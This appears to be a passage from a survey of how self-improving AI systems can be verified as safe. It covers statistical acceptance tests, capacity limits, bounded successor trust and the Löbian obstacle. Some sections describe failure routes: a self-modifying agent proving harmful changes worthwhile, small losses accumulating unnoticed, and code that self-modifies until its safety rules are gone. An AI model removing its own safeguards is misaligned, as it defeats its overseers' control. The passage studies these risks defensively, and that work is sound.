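The guarantee depends on a layer that the candidate cannot rewrite, which includes the test, access to the test data and the record of the remaining allowance. To change that layer, the designers would need a separate argument that the new test is valid. Statistical testing therefore keeps part of the substrate fixed, much as Milawa's rule for switching checkers does.

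*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) sets two conditions for safe self-improvement. Over the whole series of changes, the probabilities of accepting an unsafe change must have a finite sum, while the probabilities of accepting a good one must add up to infinity. If the second sum is finite, the system will almost certainly stop improving at some point.

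Wu and colleagues show that these aims conflict if the strength of evidence from a single test has a fixed limit. Suppose no result is more than 1,000 times as likely for a good change as for a useless one. The chance of accepting a good change is then at most 1,000 times the allowed chance of accepting a useless one. If these allowed chances add up to 5% across all tests, the system can expect to accept at most 50 changes ever. It can avoid this cap by gathering stronger evidence in later tests, which again means longer tests.

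### Allowing a share of bad changes

Designers who can tolerate an occasional mistake might limit the share of accepted changes that are bad, instead of the chance of accepting any bad change. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) presents a method, TRUST, that does this. One bad change is a smaller share of the total when more changes have been accepted, so each acceptance lets TRUST permit a larger chance of error in the next test. A language model's estimates of which proposals are promising help determine how this allowance for error is divided.

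TRUST was tested on reading and programming tasks with two language models. When a system accepted every change that raised the validation score, about 46% of the accepted changes made the agent worse. With TRUST, fewer than 3% did, and the average score still rose by almost 25 percentage points.

A limit on the share of accepted changes that are bad is much weaker than a limit on the chance of ever accepting a bad one. A system that accepts 1,000 changes with a limit of 5% may accept 50 bad ones on average, which would be too many if a single bad change could be disastrous. The proof also assumes a known limit on how much reusing test data inflates a candidate's test results.

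TRUST can also ignore losses below a chosen size, which makes good changes easier to accept but lets small losses build up. With a tolerance of one point, twenty changes that each lower the score by 0.9 points would lower it by 18 points in total without breaking the rule. Statisticians who study updates to medical software call this buildup *bio-creep*.

### Changes that destroy the ability to learn

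A change can raise an agent's current score while making it worse at learning. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) identifies when an agent that keeps changing itself can lose the usual guarantee that it will learn if given enough examples.

The guarantee depends on the agent's *capacity*, measured by its VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples for which the agent has a rule to match every possible set of yes-or-no labels. An agent that labels numbers "yes" if they fall in a single interval has a VC dimension of 2. It can match any labels on two numbers, but with three it cannot label the outer two "yes" and the middle one "no". If it may use 500 intervals, its VC dimension is 1,000. It can match any labels on 1,000 numbers, even random ones, so a perfect fit to them is no evidence that it will label the next number correctly.

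Let H_reach be the collection of all the sets of rules that the agent could come to use by modifying itself. The guarantee survives if and only if

sup VC(H) < ∞, over all H in H_reach

A single limit must cover the capacity of every version the agent could reach, so that some fixed number of examples is enough for all of them. Without that limit, some later version may need more examples than the designers chose, however many they chose.

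The agent in this model changes itself only when it has a formal proof that the change immediately raises its utility. If its utility rewards a better fit to the examples and any increase in capacity, requiring proofs doesn't protect the guarantee, because the agent can prove that each change is worthwhile until the guarantee is lost. Schmidhuber's target theorem covers the whole future, so in principle it includes the harm from learning badly later, but the machine would have to prove something about that harm.

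An agent may still succeed without the guarantee. Large neural networks often learn well even though they have enough capacity to memorise their training examples. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, however, agents that kept adding capacity got worse on new data.

Wang and his co-authors propose accepting a new version only if it stays below a fixed capacity and beats the old one on separate validation data by a clear margin. Suppose the old version has a measured error of 20%, each measurement may be off by up to 2 points, and the designers want a real improvement of at least 1 point. The new version then needs a measured error of 15% or less.

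The bound on measurement error holds for all versions below the capacity limit simultaneously. If the designers fix the limit and the margin before they see the validation data, they can reuse the data for any number of changes without increasing the total risk. This avoids the shrinking allowance, but the agent can never exceed the capacity limit. The number of improvements is also limited, since an agent with a true error of 20% can accept at most 20 changes that each reduce the error by at least one percentage point.

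The theory also covers changes of substrate, here meaning only the machine's model of computation and its memory. Moving to another general-purpose computer affects speed but not what the agent can learn in principle. Moving to a machine with too little memory can make some tasks unlearnable.

### Trusting a successor for a limited time

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang describe an agent that contains a complete description of its own code. It runs a simulated copy of itself for at most T steps, evaluates what the copy does and uses the result to write its next version. Because the simulation always stops, the evaluation always produces an answer.

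Zhang, Yuan and Zhang accept that Löb's theorem prevents such an agent from fully certifying its successor. They ask only for *approximate successor trust* over the same T steps, but they do not say how large the error may be when they discuss the obstacle.

Testing could be enough for a single decision with a known deadline. If the successor in the register puzzle always makes its choice within a million steps, the parent can simulate a million steps and look at the result. But the parent then has to do all of its successor's work, which the Vingean principle was meant to avoid. The simulation also cannot reveal a fault that first appears at step 1,000,001, so unlike a proof in Fallenstein's theory Tκ, it gives people no grounds to conclude that an action is safe forever.

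Such a system could also remove its own safeguards. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang prove that a suitable starting program can reach any code through some series of self-modifications, including code without the original safety rules. They conclude that something outside the program's reach must enforce those rules, and that for now this has to be people and institutions.

### Is proof needed at all?

Years before most of these systems existed, researchers on the forum LessWrong argued about whether the Löbian obstacle was worth studying. One critic, who had worked on machine learning and program verification, thought it was the wrong problem to study. People predict their own behaviour reasonably well without running into Löb's theorem, and he saw no reason why an AI should be different. Engineers also routinely prove facts about programs, even though no method can do so for every program.

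He pointed out that an AI can choose changes that are easy to check. It could divide the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups and list every move that might occur from one group to another. The list may include impossible moves, but it must not omit any that can happen. If no sequence of listed moves leads to a bad state, the change is safe, and a program can check every sequence. He wanted to see a concrete case in which such methods fail before anyone built a new branch of logic to replace them.

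A researcher working on the obstacle replied that undecidability had never been the difficulty. The critic had himself suggested accepting only changes that come with a proof of safety. Trusting that plan means assuming that what the AI proves is true, but the AI cannot make the same assumption about its successor.

He also made the argument behind the Vingean principle. The designers of the first AI cannot check the millionth AI in detail, because a far more capable machine will have designed it. They therefore need a general reason to expect each AI to build a safe successor.

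The researcher then imagined a simulated human brain that tries to make itself superintelligent through billions of small changes while keeping its values, using ordinary careful reasoning to judge each change. He expected it either to lose its values or to stop early for lack of confidence. Formal proof was the only method he knew of that might give it enough confidence. The critic agreed that this was roughly where they differed, since he thought some form of reasoning closer to human judgement might be safe enough.

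Small risks add up over many changes, which supports the researcher's worry about testing. To make a billion changes with a total risk of 1%, an agent needs an average risk of one in 100 billion per change. To be 95% sure by testing alone that a change meets this standard, it would need about 300 billion trials of that change without a failure.

The calculation treats every change as a separate risk, but many changes may depend on the same method. Engineers need to establish only once that a compiler's method is correct, even if it optimises a billion pieces of code, and they have done this with ordinary proofs. However, a proof does not make a processor reliable to one part in 100 billion.

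Another participant took a position between the two. He did not insist on proof, and was happy for an AI to form justified beliefs in any way that works, including learning from experience. But he thought nobody yet had a formal account of an agent that can reason, "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality".
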